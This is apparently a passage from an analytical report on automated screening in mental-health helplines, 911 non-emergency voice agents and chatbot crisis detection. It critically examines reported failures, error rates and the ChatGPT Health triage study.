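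Tessa's earlier use also provided little evidence of how it would work as a replacement for the helpline. Tessa had been on NEDA's website since February 2022 and had reached 5,289 people in well over a year, while the helpline received nearly 70,000 requests in 2022 alone. The two numbers are not directly comparable because some people contacted the helpline more than once, but sending even a modest share of the helpline's users to Tessa would have changed both how many people used it and what they needed from it.

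After NEDA closed its helpline and withdrew Tessa, it still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of treatment providers. Somebody who only wanted a referral may have been better off with the map than with a reply 11 days later. The suicidal 11-year-old would probably have done better with a 988 counsellor than with a volunteer who had no crisis training, if she was willing to start again with another service. The people with the most to lose were probably those who did not think they were ill enough for a crisis line and had nobody else to tell. Reporters did not follow them, so we don't know how many found other help.

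A helpline that replaces all its staff and volunteers with software puts at risk everyone who needs to talk to a person, and it has no fallback if the software fails. NEDA could take down its chatbot, Tessa, in a day, but rebuilding a network of trained volunteers would take much longer.

### Automated questions before a counsellor answers

In WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, NEDA volunteer Faith Fischetti wondered why the charity couldn't keep its human helpline and add a chatbot that screened people at any hour and sent them to a crisis line if necessary. Her suggestion has advantages for a busy helpline.

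Suppose ten people are waiting for one counsellor, who becomes free every two minutes, and the person in most danger joined last. If the counsellor takes them in order, that person waits 20 minutes. If automated questions identify the danger, the wait can fall to two minutes. The questions don't delay anyone, because all ten would be waiting anyway. They can also save the counsellor from asking for basic facts.

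If a counsellor is free, however, the same questions only delay the conversation, and some people may give up before they finish answering. Software can also put people in the wrong order. If it misses the person in most danger, that person still waits at least 20 minutes, and longer if it moves new arrivals ahead of them. If a line uses screening to decide who gets a human at all, someone the software misses may never reach one.

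When a Gizmodo reporter wrote "I hate my body" to Tessa, the chatbot did not respond. When the reporter sent a message about self-harm, it asked whether they had recently had thoughts of suicide. Instead of answering, the reporter asked why it had ignored the earlier messages. Tessa replied "That is good to hear" and started again from its introduction, apparently because it had treated the question as a "no". If it had been used to decide who should speak to a counsellor, it might have sent a suicidal person away.

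A lawsuit against 988 alleges harm on a line where automated questions came before a counsellor. Lisa Zoroya filed it in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after the suicide of her husband, Anthony. WPXI's *Lawsuit accuses 988 Lifeline, care providers of systemic failures* (3 December 2026) lists other defendants, including Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988; the hospital group UPMC; and Resolve Crisis Center. The report includes no response from the defendants to the allegations.

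The suit alleges that Anthony Zoroya contacted 988 on 30 December 2024 and reached an automated system instead of a trained counsellor. He answered its prompts and noted that he had access to his intended means of suicide. The system then connected him to a crisis counsellor, who communicated with him until he stopped responding. The suit claims that nobody then tried to follow up or arranged for police or other responders to check that he was safe. He was dead by 31 December.

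Four days later, Nicol (2026) reported more starkly, in the headline of *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*, that an "AI chatbot" had answered the national suicide hotline. The summary below the headline, which cites the family's suit, adds that the chatbot asked about the man's pain level and a survey after he had described how he was going to kill himself. The two reports probably concern the same case, since both describe a suit over a suicide in Allegheny County after an automated reply from the hotline. But Nicol's summary describes a firefighter from Munhall, while WPXI's report describes a man from Gibsonia, on the other side of Pittsburgh, and does not mention his job. He could have lived in one place and served in the other.

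If it is the same case, the headline leaves out the important fact that a counsellor took over, in WPXI's account. WPXI also refers to an automated system with prompts, which could be a fixed questionnaire that puts the same questions to everybody rather than a chatbot. A question about pain followed by a survey would fit a questionnaire at least as well as an AI-generated conversation. Establishing what kind of software it was would require the complaint itself or the system's records.

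What might have gone wrong depends on whether the system was a fixed questionnaire or a chatbot. A fixed questionnaire continues to its next question after an alarming answer unless programmed to do otherwise. A chatbot might react to the answer, but might react badly. Either system could have helped by telling the counsellor at once that the man had access to the means. If the counsellor saw that answer, the alleged failure to send help was a human failure that could have happened without any automation. If the answer never reached the counsellor, the screening may have hidden the fact that would have made the man's silence most alarming. WPXI's report does not establish which happened.

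Even then, Lisa Zoroya would need to show that a counsellor who had answered first would have acted differently and in time. The suits against OpenAI face the same difficulty, although 988's records should show more about what the human helper knew. Emergency phone lines are also starting to use software to question callers, and they face a similar problem with even less time.

### Software beside a human line

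Several newer eating disorder chatbots have a narrower role than the one NEDA announced for Tessa. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, tested a rule-based chatbot that gives a single session of support to people aged 16 and over who are waiting for treatment. These people are already in the queue for human care, so the chatbot only fills part of the wait. It could still do harm if someone felt slightly better and left the queue, or if a clinic tolerated longer waits because the chatbot was available.

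Other chatbots try to bring more people to human help instead of replacing it. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues studied one in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*. It encourages people to seek treatment after an online screening questionnaire has identified an eating disorder. It works only if the user goes on to a human service, which then needs enough staff to take them. A chatbot that sent thousands more people to NEDA's helpline in 2022 would have lengthened waits that were already 11 days for some people.

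When software only gives information, it is harder to tell whether it supplements human help or replaces it. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of users of a rule-based education chatbot, covering their satisfaction and the effects they had noticed. Many people with eating disorders never get evidence-based support, so the chatbot may well reach some who would otherwise have none. But a survey of satisfied users can't show how many of them would have called a helpline instead.

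Keeping the human line open limits the damage from a bad automated answer, because people who notice that something is wrong can turn to a person. It does not protect those who trust the answer, and it lasts only as long as the organisation keeps paying for staff. Tessa ran alongside NEDA's helpline for more than a year before NEDA announced that the helpline would close.

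## Automated call-taking at emergency call centres

Emergency call centres have been more cautious than NEDA was. Most that use a voice agent (software that answers the phone and talks with the caller) put it on the non-emergency line and leave 911 to people. New Orleans is an exception, though its agent takes only certain 911 calls about car crashes. A voice agent on the non-emergency line can still affect 911 callers, because in many centres the same people answer both lines.

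### Why centres want the software

People call non-emergency lines about matters such as barking dogs, gun permits and past car break-ins, and these calls can far outnumber emergency calls. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (public safety answering points, or 911 centres) describes the centre in Arlington County, Virginia, where he is operations manager. In 2022 the centre processed 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 emergency calls, and handled 839 cardiac arrests. About 24,000 calls concerned fire alarms, mostly because Virginia requires owners to report an alarm that is out of service, and about 19,000 concerned towed vehicles. Calls on these two subjects took up three hours of every shift.

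Emergency call centres usually answer 911 calls before non-emergency ones. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026) explains that operators on the city's non-emergency line must answer any waiting 911 calls before they take a routine one. The police department considered giving the non-emergency line its own staff but concluded that this would slow 911 service. Under such a rule, non-emergency callers do most of the waiting, and a 911 caller waits only when every call-taker is on a call.

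Software can make it much rarer for all of a centre's call-takers to be busy at once. Suppose a small centre has four call-takers, each on the phone 60% of the time. If their calls are independent, all four are busy 13% of the time. If software takes over a third of their work, each is busy 40% of the time, and all four are busy less than 3% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because emergencies come in bursts and a call-taker can already put a noise complaint on hold to answer a 911 call.

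Some evidence from Los Angeles suggests that adding operators speeds up answering, though the gain varies. On 4 August 2024, with 24 operators assigned to 911, the centre answered 45% of about 8,300 calls within 15 seconds. On the same date in 2025, with 34 operators and slightly fewer calls, it answered 65%. On 31 August, however, with seven more operators than a year earlier, the share rose by less than five percentage points. Los Angeles added capacity by hiring, which is slow because a new operator needs about a year of training. A voice agent is quicker to set up and can be cheaper. La Crosse County, Wisconsin, paid about $67,000 for its agent's first year, roughly the cost of one employee, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin in What's Expected to Be an AI*.

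### One call, step by step

A woman whose husband has been confused since lunch and keeps dropping things might call the non-emergency line to ask whether any clinic is still open. She thinks he is overtired, but he may be having a stroke.

The agent answers at once. In Arlington, it tells callers to hang up and dial 911 if they have an emergency, then asks why they are calling. The warning doesn't help the woman, because she doesn't think this is an emergency, but the quick answer might, since she would otherwise have been on hold. A quiet caller is harder to help at this stage. Someone hiding from a violent partner may whisper or say nothing, and the software has to treat that as a possible emergency rather than a misdialled number. In Kalamazoo County, Michigan, the agent immediately transfers any caller whose needs it can't understand, according to Gov1's *Mich. communications center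 introduces AI 'dispatcher' to answer some calls*. Many other centres also use that agent, Ava, which is made by the Seattle company Aurelian.

Next, the software has to work out what the caller wants. Arlington's original system compares the caller's words with a list of phrases for each topic, which staff compiled by recording callers' reasons for about 30 days. Newer agents consider the whole statement. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office switched to one after an older keyword system took "fireworks" to mean "fire", according to Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*. That mistake is fairly safe because it sends a routine call to a human, but treating an emergency as routine can be dangerous. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a former paramedic who teaches at Northeastern University, gives the example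 of a caller who says a patient has "the sugar", meaning diabetes. The software can also miss an emergency because a strong accent or a loud television makes it mishear. The woman speaks clearly, but she opens with a question about clinic hours, so software that settles on a topic too early will treat her call as a request for information.

The agent also has to detect signs of an emergency throughout the call. In two Wisconsin counties, Ava responds to "hot words" such as "injuries", "weapons" and "crash", and transfers anyone who seems to be in danger. When a television reporter tested it by calling about chest pain, it offered to transfer the call to a dispatcher (CBS 58, *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*). Chest pain is an easy case because the caller names a well-known symptom, whereas the woman mentions only tiredness and a clinic. A good call-taker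 might ask when the confusion began, or hear the husband slurring his words in the background. Cory Lynch, who supervises operations at La Crosse County's centre, doubts that AI will pick up such noises or a change in a caller's tone. Wood worries about callers who speak in code, such as a victim of domestic violence who pretends to order a pizza. Both were giving opinions, not test results, and voice software is improving quickly.

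Finally, the agent resolves the call, routes it to another office or transfers it to a call-taker. When Arlington's system recognises a topic, it asks the caller to confirm the topic, offers to text a link to the right web page, and ends the call. Arlington first used it for a severe storm, when people called about fallen trees, power cuts and broken traffic lights. A caller who confirmed that the call was about the storm could get a link even if a tree had fallen on an occupied car, unless they asked for a person.

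A transfer works better if the call-taker doesn't have to start again. In Clark County, Washington, the agent passes along the information it has gathered, according to *Meet AVA*, a guide from CRESA, the county's 911 agency. But a transfer can also mean more waiting. In San Diego County, callers join a queue if the agent can't place them or if they ask for a dispatcher. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports an average hold of 128 seconds on one Tuesday in March. The woman would probably reach a person in a couple of minutes if the agent sent her to that queue, but no call-taker would hear about her husband if it gave her the clinic's hours and ended the call.

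### The New Orleans system

Karl Fasold, New Orleans's 911 director, says in WWL's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that a car crash in the city typically brings in 20 or more 911 calls. Someone reporting a heart attack can be left waiting behind them. Fasold's agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), uses software from Carbyne to handle these repeat calls.

The agent takes a call only after someone has reported a crash and the centre has notified responders. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) lists two further conditions: all call-takers must be busy, and the new call must come from within 200 metres of the crash. The agent then asks whether the call is about the accident at that location. Any answer other than yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the answer is yes, the agent says 911 knows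 about the accident. It asks callers to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and tells the others they may hang up.

The agent can't send responders, decide how urgent a call is or end the call itself, according to Fox News. OPCD also told the outlet that the agent is not a large language model like ChatGPT, and that OPCD trained it on local 911 recordings so it would understand New Orleans accents and street names.

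Sources differ on when the agent began operating. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* announced in June 2023 that the agent would start in the last quarter of that year, and OPCD now gives the date as fall 2023. But Fasold's August 2026 statement, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, refers to "the past two years", which would mean 2024. Fall 2023 is more likely because it fits the original plan and Fasold may have been speaking loosely.

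Most people heard of the system through a misleading headline. On 28 July 2026 the Shreveport Times published Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), whose headline continued "instead of a human". The article presented the tool as new and left out the 200-metre limit and the condition that all call-takers must be busy. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, and worried residents called the city council and the mayor's office, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). On 10 August the Shreveport Times added the missing conditions and changed the headline to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026).

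Critics also object that nobody tells callers they are talking to AI. GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a reprint of a local newspaper report, confirms this but adds that the voice is obviously not human. *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, has an overstated title, since OPCD announced the system in 2023. The entry lists the system as a hazard, with no reported harm. Even so, telling callers could make them safer. Someone who thinks a call-taker has said "we are aware of it" may assume that a person has considered their report, when the software has only matched their location and recorded a yes.

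The same newspaper report describes a case that seems to conflict with OPCD's rules, under which the agent should not answer the first call about any incident. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street. Fasold said the agent answered the first two 911 calls and then passed them to a human, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. Staff may have already logged another crash nearby, or the system may have worked differently at the time. The delay was short and both callers reached a person, but OPCD should explain why the agent took those calls.

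OPCD says it reviewed every call the agent took in its first three months and found no errors. Carbyne reports that the system handled more than 3,500 events in 90 days. If OPCD reviewed about that many calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, at 95% confidence. (The upper limit after finding no errors in *n* independent cases is about 3/*n*.) The review could also have missed some errors. If a caller said yes about the wrong crash and hung up, the recording could sound just like a correct call.

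The reported benefits are also estimates from the people who run or sell the system. Fasold thinks it saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day, in a centre that is about 40% short of full staffing. Carbyne says distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds faster on average", which is hard to interpret because "up to" describes the best result and "on average" a typical one.

### A second crash inside the 200 metres

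Suppose two cars collide at a junction at 5:40 p.m., and the centre logs the crash and sends an ambulance. At 5:55 another car hits a cyclist 150 metres away, around a corner. A passer-by calls 911 while all the call-takers are busy. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, or several city blocks, so the passer-by may be inside it but unable to see the first crash.

The agent asks whether he is calling about the accident at the junction. If he says no, or starts to describe the cyclist, he goes back to the queue and loses only a few seconds. But if he doesn't know the street names, he may assume the agent means the accident in front of him and say yes. The agent then tells him that 911 already knows. He wasn't involved and thinks he has nothing to add, so he hangs up, and no ambulance comes unless somebody else reports the cyclist. Fasold told WWL that the centre doesn't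 treat such calls as abandoned and so doesn't have to call back.

Without the agent, he would have waited in the queue. If he had stayed on the line, a call-taker would have asked where he was, and if he had hung up, the centre would have tried to call him back. In this case the agent displaces both chances of reaching a person. The cyclist and the driver are better protected because the agent asks anyone involved to stay on the line, but the cyclist may be unconscious and the driver may have fled.

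More witnesses make this outcome less likely. If each witness has a 70% chance of saying yes and hanging up, the chance that nobody reports the second crash is 70% with one witness, 17% with five and below 0.1% with 20. These figures assume that witnesses make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because they all hear the same question and may misunderstand it in the same way. The risk is greatest where there are only one or two witnesses, such as on a side street.

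Human dispatchers can also mistake a new incident for one already reported. Wood recalls that while a team was treating a badly injured person, a call came in about a similar injury nearby. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until someone asked why anybody would be calling 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling the scene. They then realised it was a different crash. OPCD could build that reasoning into the system by having the agent ask whether the caller can see police or an ambulance, or by sending all calls to humans once a crash is more than a few minutes old, but its published description mentions neither measure.

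### What other centres report

Centres elsewhere have mostly reported how many calls their automated agents take. Lake County, Indiana, adopted the AI agent Ava during a staffing shortage, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes the 911 director of Monterey County, California. FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* reports results from Florida.

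| Centre | Reported result | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Lake County, Indiana | Ava took more than 35,000 calls "within just months" | CBS News report |
| San Diego County, first week | The agent diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers | Sheriff's Office |
| San Diego County, later | The agent "deflected" 71% of non-emergency calls | Motorola Solutions, the vendor |
| Monterey County, California | The system resolved 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) without a call-taker in April 2024 | The centre's director |
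| Volusia County, Florida | Ava "resolved" 98.5% of non-emergency reports | County officials |
| Arlington County, Virginia | Callers used automated workflows 74,601 times from May 2024 to February 2025 | The centre's operations manager |

The 35,000 calls in Lake County are a substantial share of the centre's calls, but probably not most of them. Lake County Emergency Communications answers more than 670,000 calls a year, so 35,000 would be about a fifth of the total if they came in over three months, or a tenth if over six.

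The two San Diego figures may not measure the same thing. Motorola doesn't define "deflection", and its agent sends some callers to dispatchers who work from home. The Sheriff's Office was planning a team of ten such dispatchers and expected the team to help divert nearly half of the non-emergency calls. If the 71% includes calls that this team answered, it is partly the work of human dispatchers. The Sheriff's Office also reported that callers waited 128 seconds for a dispatcher on one Tuesday, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. That is a large improvement, but the comparison covers one day in each year and only the non-emergency line, so it doesn't show whether 911 callers got through faster.

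Arlington had 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Kane attributes the drop to automation, but the county had also hired an outside company to take notifications about towed vehicles. These notifications had accounted for about 19,300 calls a year, or about 9,700 in six months, so the contractor could explain more than 40% of the drop.

Volusia County's 98.5% figure would be impressive if it measured how many callers got what they needed, but it could instead measure how often Ava completed a report and ended the call. In that case, a call would count as a success even if Ava gave a woman clinic hours while her husband was having a stroke.

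Other centres are at an earlier stage. Fairfax County, Virginia, briefly tested an agent in English and Spanish on 19 August 2025. More than 30% of calls to its non-emergency line in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information. The county limited the test to calls that needed no police, fire or ambulance response, but planned a second phase in which the agent would also take some reports of theft and minor damage. In Massachusetts, Westcomm Regional Dispatch announced that it would gradually introduce multilingual software for non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah scheduled its launch for 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

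### Shorter queues and missed emergencies

The best argument for these agents is that the old arrangement was also dangerous. People with real emergencies have always called the wrong line, and many waited on hold. Motorola reports that some callers in San Diego County waited 20 minutes before learning that they had called the wrong agency. An agent that answers at once and recognises chest pain can transfer the caller to a dispatcher within seconds. Callers to 911 also benefit if more call-takers are free. The captain who runs San Diego County's dispatch centre expects dispatchers to be more rested, which may improve their work.

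The main argument against automated call-taking is that an agent can end a call that a person would have recognised as an emergency. A caller on hold is still waiting for a human, but a caller who has been sent a link before the agent ends the call may think the matter is settled. An agent that immediately transfers most hidden emergencies saves those callers several minutes, but the few callers it misses may never speak to a human call-taker. A centre needs to know how many emergencies the agent misses to judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, and none of the reported results includes that number.

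Agents may also take on riskier work over time. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, warned Northeastern Global News about "mission creep", in which a system introduced for simple calls gradually takes over 911. Fasold has ruled out letting AI handle 911 emergencies because a mistake could kill someone, and most centres have made similar promises. WTAQ's *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that the director in Brown County, Wisconsin, also said staffing would not change. That promise matters because a centre that had cut its staff would struggle to take the calls back if the agent failed. In Onondaga County, New York, the dispatchers' union has sued to stop the county from using AI on certain non-emergency calls, as *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls*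 (2026) reports.

No independent evaluation of missed emergencies at these centres appears to exist. In October 2025 the Los Angeles police wrote that they knew of nowhere else that had successfully used technology to take non-emergency calls. The closest academic work is *Auto311* (2023), in which researchers working with Nashville's emergency centre built a system and tested it on real and simulated conversations. The system identified incident types and wrote reports well, but the researchers had not yet put it on a live line. SecureWorld's *Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues* reports that Phoenix's police planned formal evaluations of call volume and satisfaction after 30, 60 and 90 days. Those measures may not show whether the agent missed an emergency.

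Seattle's experience shows why outside checks are useful. Its fire department uses software from the Danish company Corti to listen to medical 911 calls and prompt human dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of dispatching an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that Corti credited the software in a news release with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. When the newspaper asked, the department corrected this to 32%. It had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off.

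### What a centre should publish

A centre that uses a voice agent could let outsiders judge its safety by publishing:

- how many calls the agent answered, and how many it resolved, routed elsewhere, transferred to a call-taker or lost because the caller hung up;
- how many of the resolved calls were really emergencies, based on outside reviewers' checks of a random sample and on any 911 call or ambulance trip linked to the same number or address within a day;
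- how long callers with emergencies waited between the agent's first words and a human's, including the slowest 5%;
- how errors and waits differed by language, and for callers who had strong accents, spoke quietly or called from noisy places;
- how quickly call-takers answered 911 before and after the change, with the number of staff on duty and the number of calls, so that the software doesn't get credit for new hires or a quiet month;
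- in a system like the one in New Orleans, how many callers said yes and hung up, and how many of them were calling about a different crash.

The random sample has to be large. If one resolved call in 1,000 is a missed emergency, reviewers need to check about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching for later 911 calls takes less work, and a caller whom the agent failed may well call the same centre again.

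## How a system recognises an emergency, and how often it misses one

The voice agents on non-emergency lines have to find a few emergencies among thousands of routine calls. Chatbots have the same task on a much larger scale, and their makers usually combine two methods. The language model that writes the replies also assesses how serious the situation is, and a separate detector scores the messages. A score above a set threshold triggers an action, such as showing a banner with the number of a crisis line.

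### The model's judgement and the detector

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal intent with sympathy and direct the person to professional help, which in the United States means the 988 hotline. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block replies that go against this training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a small AI model to scan active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the model detects them, a banner shows the user how to reach a helpline or a trained professional. The model also flags fiction on these subjects, so users writing stories may see the banner too.

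When the model itself judges whether there is an emergency, it can use the whole conversation and reply with a question if something is unclear. But its judgement can get worse as the conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. Scott Winters alleges a similar decline in the medical advice he received.

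A detector applies the same test to the first message and the five-hundredth, and engineers can move its threshold without retraining the chatbot. But OpenAI found that its classifiers had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. A detector that scores each message separately can also miss danger that builds up slowly. Someone might mention giving away a pet on Monday, say on Wednesday that they have stopped going to work, and thank the chatbot for everything on Friday, without any one message being alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces updates meant to catch risk that emerges over time.

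### Why most alarms are false

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, according to Medical Economics, but only one or two users in every thousand. When so few users show these signs, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is very accurate.

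At OpenAI's rate, 1,500 in a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% (both invented for this example) would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. About 12% of its 11,335 flags would be correct.

Such a detector is still useful, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as an average user. But about seven in eight flagged users are not at risk. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

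Lowering the threshold finds more of the people at risk and raises more false alarms. The middle row of this table repeats the example, and the other two use further invented values for the same detector:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | about 1,000 | 51% |
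| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low | 98% | 95% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 30 false alarms for each extra person found, and lowering it from middle to low adds more than 300.

The best threshold for flagging a user depends on what the flag does. Let *p* be the chance that the user is at risk, *M* the harm that a flag prevents if they are, and *F* the harm that it causes if they aren't. Flagging does more good than harm when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the flag sends the police to someone's home, and *M* is 20 times *F*, the system should act only when *p* is above about 5%. If the flag only shows a banner, *M* might be 1,000 times *F*, and the cut-off falls to 0.1%. The average user is above that, so the rule would always show everybody the banner.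 People would then stop noticing it, which would reduce *M*, so there is a reason to show even a banner selectively.

A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, but the gains usually come from higher specificity. In the example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would identify the 150 people the detector missed, but the share of correct flags would rise only from 12% to 13%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would increase that share to 57%.

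Whether a developer reports specificity per message or per user also matters. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, and each user sends 50 messages a week. If the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless users will get at least one false flag in a week, so a specificity of 99.9% per message corresponds to a weekly specificity of about 95% per user.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If OpenAI wrongly counted just one in every 1,000 users, those users would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The estimate also leaves out people who are planning suicide but never mention it to ChatGPT.

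OpenAI's post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detector. It reports that the updated GPT-5 model followed OpenAI's policies in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. But they were already known to be about suicide, so the test mainly measures how well the model responds, and much less whether it would detect such conversations among millions of others. Clinicians who rated the responses in this and two related areas agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for a good response is also somewhat uncertain.

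### The test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing how well it judged medical urgency (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians rated the urgency of these 60 cases on a four-level scale. They chose a single correct level for half (the clear cases) and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest (the borderline cases).

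The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. With two options for each of the four factors, every case had 16 variants, which gave 960 responses in all. Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick one of the four levels even if it would normally ask a question first. These are the results for the clear cases:

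| Correct level | Cases | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health got 35% of nonurgent presentations and 48% of emergencies right, so its failure rates were 65% and 52%. The abstract makes the 35% and 48% sound like failure rates, because it says failures were concentrated in "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". The chatbot under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, but across all the clear cases it under-triaged in 9% of responses. The Pulse article *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* wrongly states that it under-triaged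 more than half of all the cases it saw.

The 52% is based on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, each condition appeared in two versions, making four emergency cases. Each case had 16 nearly identical variants, so the 64 responses do not represent 64 different patients. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 responses, always by recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma.

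The asthma patient was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In at least one response, ChatGPT Health described the raised carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. For ketoacidosis, it chose the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses, so Healthcare Brew (2026) overstates the failure in reporting that it didn't send these patients to hospital. All five errors came in the version with test results, some of which ChatGPT Health described as reassuring. For patients who could safely stay at home, including test results cut the share it unnecessarily sent to a doctor from 95% to 34%.

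The miss rate depends heavily on which emergencies are counted. The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, and ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 responses. Adding these to the other 64 responses would cut the miss rate from 52% to 17%. However, for 24 of the borderline cases, including appendicitis and a suspected mini-stroke, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time, and a stricter panel would have counted some of those responses as misses.

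The scenario closest to the case of the man with chest pain was probably new chest pain on exertion, which the physicians rated as needing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. ChatGPT Health never rated it as less urgent than that. The man had pain at rest that would not go away, which is more worrying and which the study did not test.

### When a friend says it is nothing

In some variants, the patient reported a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull of an early opinion on a later judgement. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient reported such a comment and in 3.3% when the patient did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

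The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The raw percentages give odds of 0.154 and 0.034, a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same scenario, and recommendations were much easier to change in some scenarios than in others. The comment changed about one extra recommendation in ten.

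Some of the comments were false alarms rather than false reassurance. Of the 40 shifts in the borderline cases, with or without a comment, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more. The physicians still accepted the level of care in 30 of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a comment. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or an emergency department, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 13% of responses with a comment and 18% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore shows that a friend's opinion can change a close decision, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies.

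Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out important differences. The gap in under-triage between Black and white patients could have been as large as 8 percentage points in one direction or 14 in the other.

### Erratic crisis banners

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The researchers checked for the banner in 224 responses to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, a 27-year-old man had thought of a method. When he described only his symptoms and history, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none, although he was in the same danger.

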